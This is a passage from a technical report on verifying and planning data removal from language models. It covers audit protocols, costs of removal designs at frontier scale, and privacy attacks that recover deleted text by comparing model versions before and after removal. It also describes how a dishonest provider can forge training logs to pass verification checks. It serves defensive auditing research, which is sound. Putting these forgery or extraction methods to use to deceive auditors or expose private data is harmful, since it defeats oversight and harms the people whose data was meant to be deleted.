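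*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports that forgeries are easier to detect than this suggests. Rounding makes even an honest rerun differ slightly from the original, so the researchers compared the errors from honest reruns with those from forgeries, on models with up to 5.7 million weights. Forging a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times as large as honest ones, or 100 times in the least precise number format they tried. Forging a single example in a large batch sometimes left errors close to the honest range.

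Repeating a run on the same type of GPU with deterministic settings gave an honest error of exactly zero. This is a good reason to keep the replay log described earlier, since an auditor who expects identical bits can reject any difference. Between two types of GPU, the honest error was about 100 times what an auditor would normally see on one type, so a strict auditor with the wrong hardware would reject an honest developer.

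Even an accurate log may not be enough to show that the data is gone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest provider can pass both rerun checks and planted-data checks while keeping information from the forget set. The auditor therefore has to restrict the developer's choices during training as well as check the log.

### Evidence about the procedure

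A signature on a log shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but the entries may have been false from the start. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider controls the whole pipeline and can alter logs or tune the final model to pass the checks. The developer can make such tampering much harder by giving an outside party hashes of the data, the log and every checkpoint during the original run, before anyone knows which documents will have to be removed.

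A matching hash can't rule out a second copy on another server, an altered repost, or secret training on files outside the list.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also uses hashes to control the order of the data. It combines the hashes of all the documents into a random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of training. Changing one document changes the whole order, so the developer can't arrange batches to its advantage. A replay has to keep the original order, but an auditor can still check that order after documents are deleted, because recomputing the seed requires only the documents' hashes, including those of the deleted ones.

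In their next test, an auditor compares losses at neighbouring checkpoints to tell whether the developer trained on the listed data in the listed order. This works because a model's advantage on a text over comparable unseen text usually peaks just after it trains on that text, then fades. On a 124-million-parameter model, the test exposed invented checkpoints and sections pasted in from another run. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% of the original training compute.

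The memory test can't detect training on documents the auditor doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues also say that their full method doesn't deal with small secret additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. A removal claim is easier to check because the auditor has the forget set. The auditor could measure the loss on the publisher's 40,000 articles at each new checkpoint and look for a sudden drop. Nobody has tested this use, and a single web page might cause too small a drop to detect.

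The auditor can also rerun parts of the training, which can expose secretly added documents even when the auditor doesn't know what they are. Suppose the log covers 100 segments and the auditor repeats five at random. If the developer secretly used the articles in one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking it. If the developer used them in 20 segments, the auditor has a 68% chance of picking at least one. The auditor should choose the segments only after the developer has handed over the checkpoint hashes, and should include some where the original run used the forget set. If the developer had used the articles only in the last phase of training, it would be practical for the auditor to repeat that whole phase.

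To rerun training, the auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on a secure cluster that both the auditor and the developer trust. Their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance, so the developer needs separate evidence that it repeated the later stages.

Secure hardware can provide evidence without a rerun. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which an outsider can trace to the chip's manufacturer. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this to language models with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system measures the dataset, the training operation and the resulting model, then signs the three measurements together.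 It hashes each record as the program reads it, so nobody can swap a file between the check and the training. The overhead was under 11% for common operations.

An attestation like this would show that a certain dataset produced a certain model, without revealing either. It wouldn't show that the dataset was free of reposts. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which matters if the developer has physical access to it.

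Older secure hardware protects only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside this protected area is often impractical. Its design runs the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs and rechecks a random sample of it inside the protected area. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces trusted hardware with cryptographic proofs that every batch came from a dataset fixed beforehand. The proofs cover only a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter, so they suit removable modules better than pretraining.

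### Testing the model

Tests of the model's behaviour can catch honest mistakes that even a perfect log would repeat, such as overlooking a reposted copy of the data. These tests can disprove a claim that the data was removed, but they can never prove it.

The best check is to compare the model with one retrained without the forget set. Nobody will train a second frontier model for this, but a developer can train two small models, one with the forget set and one without, run the removal procedure on the first, and compare the result with the second. Brimhall and colleagues compared edited image classifiers with retrained controls and could tell them apart for all four editing methods they tried. But passing this test on a small model is only weak evidence that the procedure works on a large one. Choi and colleagues found that the short-lived memory in their test became stronger as models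 grew, so a trace too faint to detect in the small model may be easy to detect in the full one.

*Membership inference* tests whether a model trained on a particular example. The simplest version checks whether the loss on the example is unusually low. Stronger versions train many other models, some with the example and some without, to learn how models behave on it in each case. After a removal, the test has to distinguish the removed examples from examples the model never trained on.

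Average scores can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attacker can only guess for 990 documents but identifies the other 10 with certainty. The average accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless even though those 10 documents have no protection. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore test examples one at a time and deliberately choose vulnerable ones. After applying a form of gradient ascent, they could still identify up to 54% of the short text sequences it had supposedly removed, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Random guessing would have identified 1%. They also point out that an edited model can match a retrained one in overall accuracy but treat individual examples differently.

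An auditor can use the same kind of guess to test a procedure that comes with a formal guarantee. In the simplest case, the auditor prepares two batches, tosses a coin, has the developer train on one and remove it, and keeps the other out entirely. The auditor then guesses from the final model which was which. If the guarantee holds with tolerance ε (and δ at zero), the guess can be right at most

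e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε))

of the time. At ε = 0 that is 50%. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over many repeats has shown that ε is at least about 1.1.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) applied a version of the audit with more batches to images and Shakespeare's text. Two methods with proven guarantees, one of which returns to an earlier checkpoint, had very small lower bounds, consistent with those guarantees. Methods without proofs often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At 50, some outcome could be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after removal as after retraining, which amounts to no guarantee. The audit requires many rounds of training and removal, so a frontier developer could practically run it only on small models.

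The publisher could run its own test using *planted documents*. Before supplying its archive, it would write 20 pairs of invented sentences, toss a coin to choose one from each pair, hide the chosen sentence in an article and keep the other private. If nothing remains after removal, the model should assign the planted sentence a higher probability in about 10 of the pairs. A score of 15 or more would happen by chance only 2% of the time. The test would also catch reposts that the developer missed, because they contain the same sentences.

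A score of 10 is weak evidence of removal unless the old model scored much higher. A sentence that appears once may leave no measurable trace even before removal, so the publisher should test the old model first. The publisher also has to keep the list of planted sentences secret, or the developer could remove only those sentences. People whose home pages were in the training data years ago can't use this method because it is too late to plant anything.

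*Extraction tests* give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. The pass mark shouldn't be zero matches. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), models retrained without the forget set still completed 0.4–1.3% of its passages exactly, so 4 to 13 matches per 1,000 passages would be normal in a similar test. The auditor should test the exact version that customers use, including any rounding of the weights.

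*Relearning tests* check for hidden knowledge that ordinary questions miss, and many edited models have failed them. The tests need a control model that never had the data, because the practice text itself teaches the subject. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 attacks and defences and found that later fine-tuning exposed more than rounding did. The defences were generally not robust, so an auditor shouldn't accept a defence in place of a test.

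### When exact removal leaks

A perfect removal can expose the deleted text to someone who has both the old model and the new one. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with about 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, on several datasets. To remove a tenth of the data, they fine-tuned the original pretrained models again without it. Their attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question in the dataset about invented authors, and tried to recover the rest. The table shows how often the attacker recovered it exactly.

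| Deleted text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

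In a separate test on simulated patient records, an attacker who knew details such as a name, birth date and visit date recovered 14% of the records using the old version, none using the new version, and 21% using both.

Much of the leak comes from the old version of the model, but publishing the new one makes it worse. The attacker can use token probabilities saved from earlier queries instead of the old weights. These models had trained on the forget set two or three times during fine-tuning, shortly before the test, so the effect on one page from a huge pretraining run is probably much smaller, though nobody has measured it.

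People whose data stays in the model may lose privacy too. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that access to the versions of an image classifier from before and after removal makes it easier to tell which pictures are in the training data that was kept.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding noise during retraining reduced the leak to roughly that of the old version alone, but with that much noise the model was barely better on the retained text than before fine-tuning. They also mixed in unrelated data, ten times as much as they had removed, which more than doubled the computation and helped only slightly. They didn't test batching, which would combine many people's deletions in one new release. Batching should make it harder to work out whose request caused which change, but it may not protect the text itself, because the size of the forget set had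 little effect on extraction.

The most practical defence for a hosted model is to withdraw the old version when the new one is released and to hide token probabilities for both. An attacker who had saved the old probabilities would then have no new ones to compare them with, though the model's ordinary answers might still leak some information.

### Copies outside the live model

After approving the new model, an auditor still has to look for old data in tokenised files, search indexes, stored embeddings and cached answers, as well as in old checkpoints, rounded versions of the weights, adapters and student models. The list of deleted files will omit any copies missing from the inventory it was based on. The auditor can test the inventory by picking a few machines or storage accounts at random and checking whether it includes everything on them.

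The auditor should pick a back-up made before the deletion request, have the developer restore it in isolation, and check that the system applies the deletion again before any training job can read the files. A developer that encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key can also make every copy of a checkpoint unreadable by destroying its key, provided nobody saved the key or an unencrypted copy. If a court has ordered the developer to preserve some files, the developer should list them in its deletion claim, along with who can open them.

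A developer can't recall weights that the public has downloaded, even if it publishes their hashes and notifies the customers it knows. It can truthfully say it removed the articles from its current model, but they still influence the old releases. Publishing a retrained replacement also lets anyone who kept the old weights compare the two versions, which could leak the removed data. For one person's medical details, it may be safer to hold the replacement back until the next major release. However, nobody has tested whether a very different model prevents the leak, and the legal deadline may not allow the delay.

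### An acceptance checklist

Most individuals can't carry out these checks, but an auditor could do them once for each removal run, covering the nearly 60 people in a batch. The first few items mostly require documents, and if any of them fails, the later tests are pointless. An edited model can't pass items 5 and 6 the way a retrained model would, so the auditor should accept only a narrower claim about what the edited model outputs or how well it resists attack.

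| Order | Require this | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A claim that names the forget set, the model versions, the date and the grade of removal | An output filter or an edit described as exact removal |
| 2 | A search for copies and derived text, with a sample repeated by the auditor | Reposts, translations and summaries left in the retain set |
| 3 | A lineage for every checkpoint, adapter, merged model and student | A descendant that still carries the data's influence |
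| 4 | Hashes that an outsider received before the request | A log or dataset rewritten afterwards |
| 5 | Starting weights and a data order set by a fixed rule | Batches chosen to imitate the deleted data |
| 6 | Reruns of segments the auditor chose, or hardware attestation, including for later stages | A removal run that never happened, or secret use of the forget set |
| 7 | Planted sentences and membership tests on the most exposed examples, tried first on the old model | Missed copies, leaks hidden by averages, and tests too weak to find anything |
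| 8 | Extraction tests on the version in use, compared with a retrained control | Text that the model can still recite, or that rounding has restored |
| 9 | For hazards and public weights, a relearning test against a model that never had the data | Knowledge that is hidden but still in the weights |
| 10 | A trial restoration from a back-up | Deleted data that returns after a system failure |
| 11 | Withdrawal of the old version and its token probabilities | Recovery of deleted text by comparing versions |
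| 12 | A list of released weights, with hashes and notices to known holders | A claim of complete removal while old copies remain in use |

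## Choosing a design for a frontier-scale model

A developer has to choose a design before training, when it knows roughly what each design costs but not who will ask for data to be removed. To compare the costs, suppose the developer is about to train a model with 100 billion active parameters (the ones used to process any given token) on 15 trillion tokens.

### What one run costs

Developers usually estimate training computation as 6ND operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 operations. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The invented run therefore takes

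6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

*FlexOlmo* provides a realistic training speed. Its public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in three days on 512 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU. At that speed, the hypothetical run would take 7.8 million GPU-hours.

The price of GPU time is harder to estimate. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut by late November. Token prices are not a reliable guide to GPU rents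 either, because the two moved in opposite directions in 2026 (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026).

At $2.74 an hour, the run costs $21.4 million. At the other prices, it costs from $13 million to $28 million. A developer that got 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and paid $2 an hour would spend $12.5 million.

Real frontier runs are larger than the invented one. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as the invented run. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their current runs. A run 50 times the size of the invented one would cost about $1.1 billion at the same price, but the share each design has to repeat would stay the same. Developers also pay for staff, experiments and failed attempts.

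### The three requests under seven designs

The table gives the cost of the computation for each request. It assumes the developer has 10,000 GPUs, so a full run takes 33 days. The publisher's archive and the known virology papers each contain 40 million tokens, and the 1,000 people's requests come in 17 batches of 300 pages each. All the model's parameters are active, so a checkpoint at 10 bytes per parameter takes a terabyte.

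| Design | Publisher | 1,000 people, per year | Virology | Delay per removal | Extra storage | Quality loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | $21.4m | $364m | $21.4m | 33 days | None | None | Exact |
| Ten shards | $2.1m if grouped | $364m | $21.4m | 3 days for one shard, 33 for all | 2 TB | About 8 points in the nearest test | Exact, through isolation |
| Replay, shuffled data | $21.4m | $363m | $21.4m | 33 days | 100 TB | None | Exact |
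| Replay, removable data in the last 5% | $1.1m | $18m | $1.1m | 1.6 days | 1 TB | Not measured | Exact |
| Module on a frozen base | Nothing | Impractical | Nothing | Minutes | 2 GB for an adapter | 3.7–4.8 points for *FlexOlmo* | Exact, through isolation |
| Reserved neurons | Nothing | Impractical | Nothing | Minutes | Up to 20 GB per module | About 4% of training | Localisation |
| Editing | $570 | Under $100 | $570 | Hours | None | Varies; worst near the target | Approximate |

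The first four designs change the base model, so the developer also has to repeat the training that follows pretraining. If that takes 30% as much computation as pretraining, as in the earlier example, it adds $6.4 million and about ten days to each full retraining or replay. The 17 late replays for individuals would then cost $127 million a year, with $18 million going to the replays themselves and $109 million to the later training. This total assumes that every page about a private person fits in the last 5% of training, which isn't realistic.

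Full retraining on this cluster can't keep up with the individual requests, because 17 runs would take 553 days. The developer would need about 46,500 GPUs to finish each run within a week, not counting any later training.

Ten shards look attractive for the publisher, but the developer must then run ten models. Each model uses about 2N operations per token to answer, so the nine extra models add 18N operations per token. After 5 trillion tokens, the extra computation equals that of a full training run. A popular chatbot would quickly reach that total, which is a billion conversations of 5,000 tokens each.

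The estimate of quality loss for shards comes from an indirect test. *FlexOlmo* tests Branch-Train-Merge, which continues training a separate copy of a public model on each source and averages the copies' predictions. Branch-Train-Merge scored 43.4, while joint training on all the data, with more computation, scored 51.5. Models trained on shards from random weights would probably do worse than Branch-Train-Merge, because its copies had already learned from a trillion shared tokens.

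The log needed for replay is small. Abdullah X's largest test needed about 200 bytes per example. Cutting 15 trillion tokens into windows of 4,096 gives 3.7 billion examples, so the log would take up about 0.74 terabytes, less than one checkpoint. The timing of checkpoints matters more than the size of the log. When he removed 1% of the examples from late in a run, the replay still covered 40.8% of the steps. He had saved a checkpoint only every 250 of the 1,266 steps, so a replay could start up to a fifth of the run earlier than necessary. A developer that trains on removable data last should save a checkpoint exactly where that phase begins.

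The zero costs for modules and reserved neurons cover only deletion. Training an adapter on the publisher's articles costs about $57 per pass. Training an expert like those in *FlexOlmo* on 50 billion tokens would cost at least $71,000, and a model with such experts also takes more computation to run.

The virology column covers only the papers the developer has found, so even the exact designs may fail the testers' check.

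### When preparing for removal pays

Let C be the cost of a full run, and suppose a design adds a share t to it. Over the model's life, the developer expects n removals. Each would cost C without the design and aC with it. The totals are

C + nC without the design, and C + tC + naC with it,

so the design is cheaper if

t < n(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of full retrainings the design avoids. A design that adds 4% to the cost of training therefore saves money if the developer expects it to avoid more than 0.04 retrainings per model, or one for every 25 models.

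The developer can also count lost quality in t. The 4% for reserved neurons comes from GRAM's 96% score on general text in Roland and colleagues' half-labelled test. The developer would need about 4% more training to make up that loss, which would cost $0.9 million for the invented run. Extra computation for serving also belongs in t, and including it rules out full-size shards for any widely used model.

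The rule gives the wrong answer if n includes retrainings that the developer would never carry out. Suppose logging and deterministic training add 2%. With shuffled data, replay saves about 0.3% of a run on each of the 17 batches, or 5.6% in a year, so the rule favors preparing for replay. But no developer would spend $363 million on replays just because the alternative costs $364 million. Replay should be compared with the cheapest response that the requester or a regulator would accept, which is often to wait for the next model.

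### Leaving the data out of the next model

A developer that replaces its models often can block the data from appearing in the current model's outputs and leave it out of the next training run. This takes almost no extra computation, and the new model meets the standard of exact removal if it isn't trained on the old model's outputs.

Waiting for the next base model to remove data takes longer than release dates suggest, because developers finalize the training data before release. Suppose a developer trains a new base model every six months and releases it three months after finalizing the data. A request that arrives at a random time waits three months on average until the developer next finalizes the data, then three more for the release. The total wait averages six months and can reach nine. Even the shortest wait is three months, which is the most the GDPR normally allows and about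 as long as the publisher's contract allows. A new version may not remove the data at all, because developers often give the same base model further training and release it under a new name.

In the meantime, the developer needs a way to withhold the data. Lizzo and Heck describe an alternative to an output filter in which a helper model learns the forget set, and the system subtracts the helper's next-token scores from the main model's. The developer can turn the subtraction off again, and the main model's weights don't change. But both models have to run for every answer, and the method still only suppresses the data's influence without removing it from the main model.

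For scattered personal data, this is probably the best a frontier developer can do today. The developer would have to explain to a regulator why removal takes longer than the deadline, and the regulator might not accept that retraining the model to remove a few pages is disproportionate. The publisher has less reason to be patient because its contract sets a date.

Frequent replacement also weakens the case for preparation that takes a lot of computing, because the developer must repeat it for every model. Suppose an archive has a 10% chance of withdrawal in any year, and reserving neurons for it takes as much computing as 0.04 retrainings. If each model lasts two years, the reserved neurons save about 0.2 retrainings per model on average. With a life of six months they save 0.05, slightly more than they use, and with three months they save only 0.025. An adapter that costs a few hundred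 dollars to train is still worth training on computing grounds, provided it doesn't make the model noticeably worse.

Developers have said little publicly about how they plan for data removal. DeepSeek and Anthropic have published work on deterministic training, filtering and GRAM, but that work doesn't commit either company to removing pretraining data from a finished model.

### How far the evidence reaches

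The main tests of all the designs used much smaller models. The table compares the largest relevant pretraining or replay experiments with the hypothetical run.

| Design | Test | Computation in the invented run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Removable experts (*FlexOlmo*) | 7-billion-parameter base, 4 trillion tokens, two added experts | About 50 |
| Filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | About 400 |
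| Reserved neurons (GRAM) | 5 billion parameters, about 100 billion tokens | About 3,000 |
| Shared sinks (NULLs) | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | About 47,000 |
| Replay with deletions | 2.8 billion parameters, 53 minutes on one GPU | About 9 million, in GPU-hours |

Researchers have tested sharding and editing mainly on pretrained models, the largest of which had 13 or 14 billion parameters. The table omits *FlexOlmo*'s 37-billion-parameter model because it took less computation to train than the version listed.

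The gap in scale matters less for some designs than for others. A model of any size can't learn from a file it was never trained on, so the guarantee for filtering, replay or a module on a frozen base still holds at larger scale if the developer follows the procedure. It is less clear how much quality the model loses and whether the procedure can run reliably on thousands of GPUs. For reserved neurons and editing, the amount of knowledge that remains after removal is found by experiment, so the developer has to measure it again at each new scale.

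The newest *FlexOlmo* results on quality are encouraging. *FlexOlmo* added one expert for mathematics and one for code to a base trained on 4 trillion tokens, which raised the average score from 43.1 to 52.8. OLMo 2, trained further from the same base with an equal amount of computation but without separate experts, reached 49.8. However, running the model with experts took 2.5 times as much computation per token. The results would carry over to a frontier-scale model only if separately trained experts still improved an already capable base by enough to justify that extra computation.

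GRAM's results depend on more assumptions. GRAM and filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works, which they can do from general text, while larger models improve by learning the subject itself. If so, the trend should continue for a while, but it could reverse if very large models become good enough at inferring a subject from related ones.

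Their larger models also seemed harder to retrain on the removed subjects, but part of this may come from the test's design. The researchers used the same half a million tokens to retrain models of every size, so larger models got less retraining relative to their original training.

GRAM's models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while the invented run would use 150, which gives traces of virology more opportunities to build up in the shared weights. Also, at 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep departed from the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to settings that suited smaller models, and they think better settings would fix it. That is plausible, but a developer can't try several settings on a $21 million run. It could try them on a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, for about $214,000 per run.

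The pilot should go all the way to a finished product, because later training might undo GRAM's separation.

### A procedure for choosing

The developer can sort its data by the kind of request it expects.

1. *A few large sources that their owners may withdraw.* Find the reposts, keep everything out of the base, and put the text in an adapter or a searchable store. If the base really needs a source, use it only in the last 5% of training. A source with no realistic chance of withdrawal can go in the general mix.
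2. *Many scattered individuals.* Remove unneeded personal details before training and honour existing objections. When a request arrives, block the information, edit the model if people can still extract it, and keep the pages out of the next base. If the requester has a right to exact removal now, only retraining or a nearly full replay will do.
3. *A hazardous subject.* Filter it out if nobody needs it. If vetted users do, train an adapter on the filtered base, provided the labels are good. If many labels are missing, reserved neurons should leave less of the subject behind. For a public release, delete the module from the files first, and run relearning tests on what remains.

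A developer that did not prepare for data removal can only edit the model, wait or retrain. It should choose based on what the requester is entitled to, because a $570 edit is poor value if the requester can reject it.

Most developers will face all three kinds of request and need a combination of designs. Roland and colleagues have tested the central design, adapters on a filtered base model, at up to 5 billion parameters. At that size, it still closely matched separate filtered models. Its main weakness was that the adapters interfered with one another when several were on.

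For small archives, the developer could avoid the interference by training a single adapter on all of them, so that no two adapters have to work together. With ten archives of 40 million tokens each, five passes would cost about $2,900. If one publisher withdraws, the developer discards the adapter and trains a new one on the other nine archives for about $2,600, which takes about an hour on 1,000 GPUs. The removal is exact. A larger collection might need more capacity than an adapter has, in which case the developer would have to consider full experts.

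A hazard filter adds very little computation at this scale. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computation as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Filtering computation depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it, so the same process on 15 trillion tokens would add at most 0.06%, or about $12,000. Together, the filter, the adapter and a late checkpoint add less than 0.1% to the run, not counting the engineers' time.

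Whether the combination saves money therefore depends on how it affects the model's quality. If the finished model needed 2% more training to make up for the separation, that would cost about $430,000. If each of ten archives had a 1% chance of being withdrawn during the model's life, the separation would avoid 0.1 retrainings on average, worth $2.1 million, so the developer should go ahead. If the model needed 15% more training, the cost would exceed those savings, and the developer should not use the combination.

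When these parts are combined, instruction training should come before training the archive adapter, and any neurons reserved for virology should be off while the adapter trains.

The guarantee in such a system depends on the data source. The developer can promise the publishers exact removal within days. It can tell the testers only how much virology knowledge it still measures in the model after deletion. If a person's home page was in the general mix, the developer can offer to block it now and train a later model without it, and should give a date for that model.
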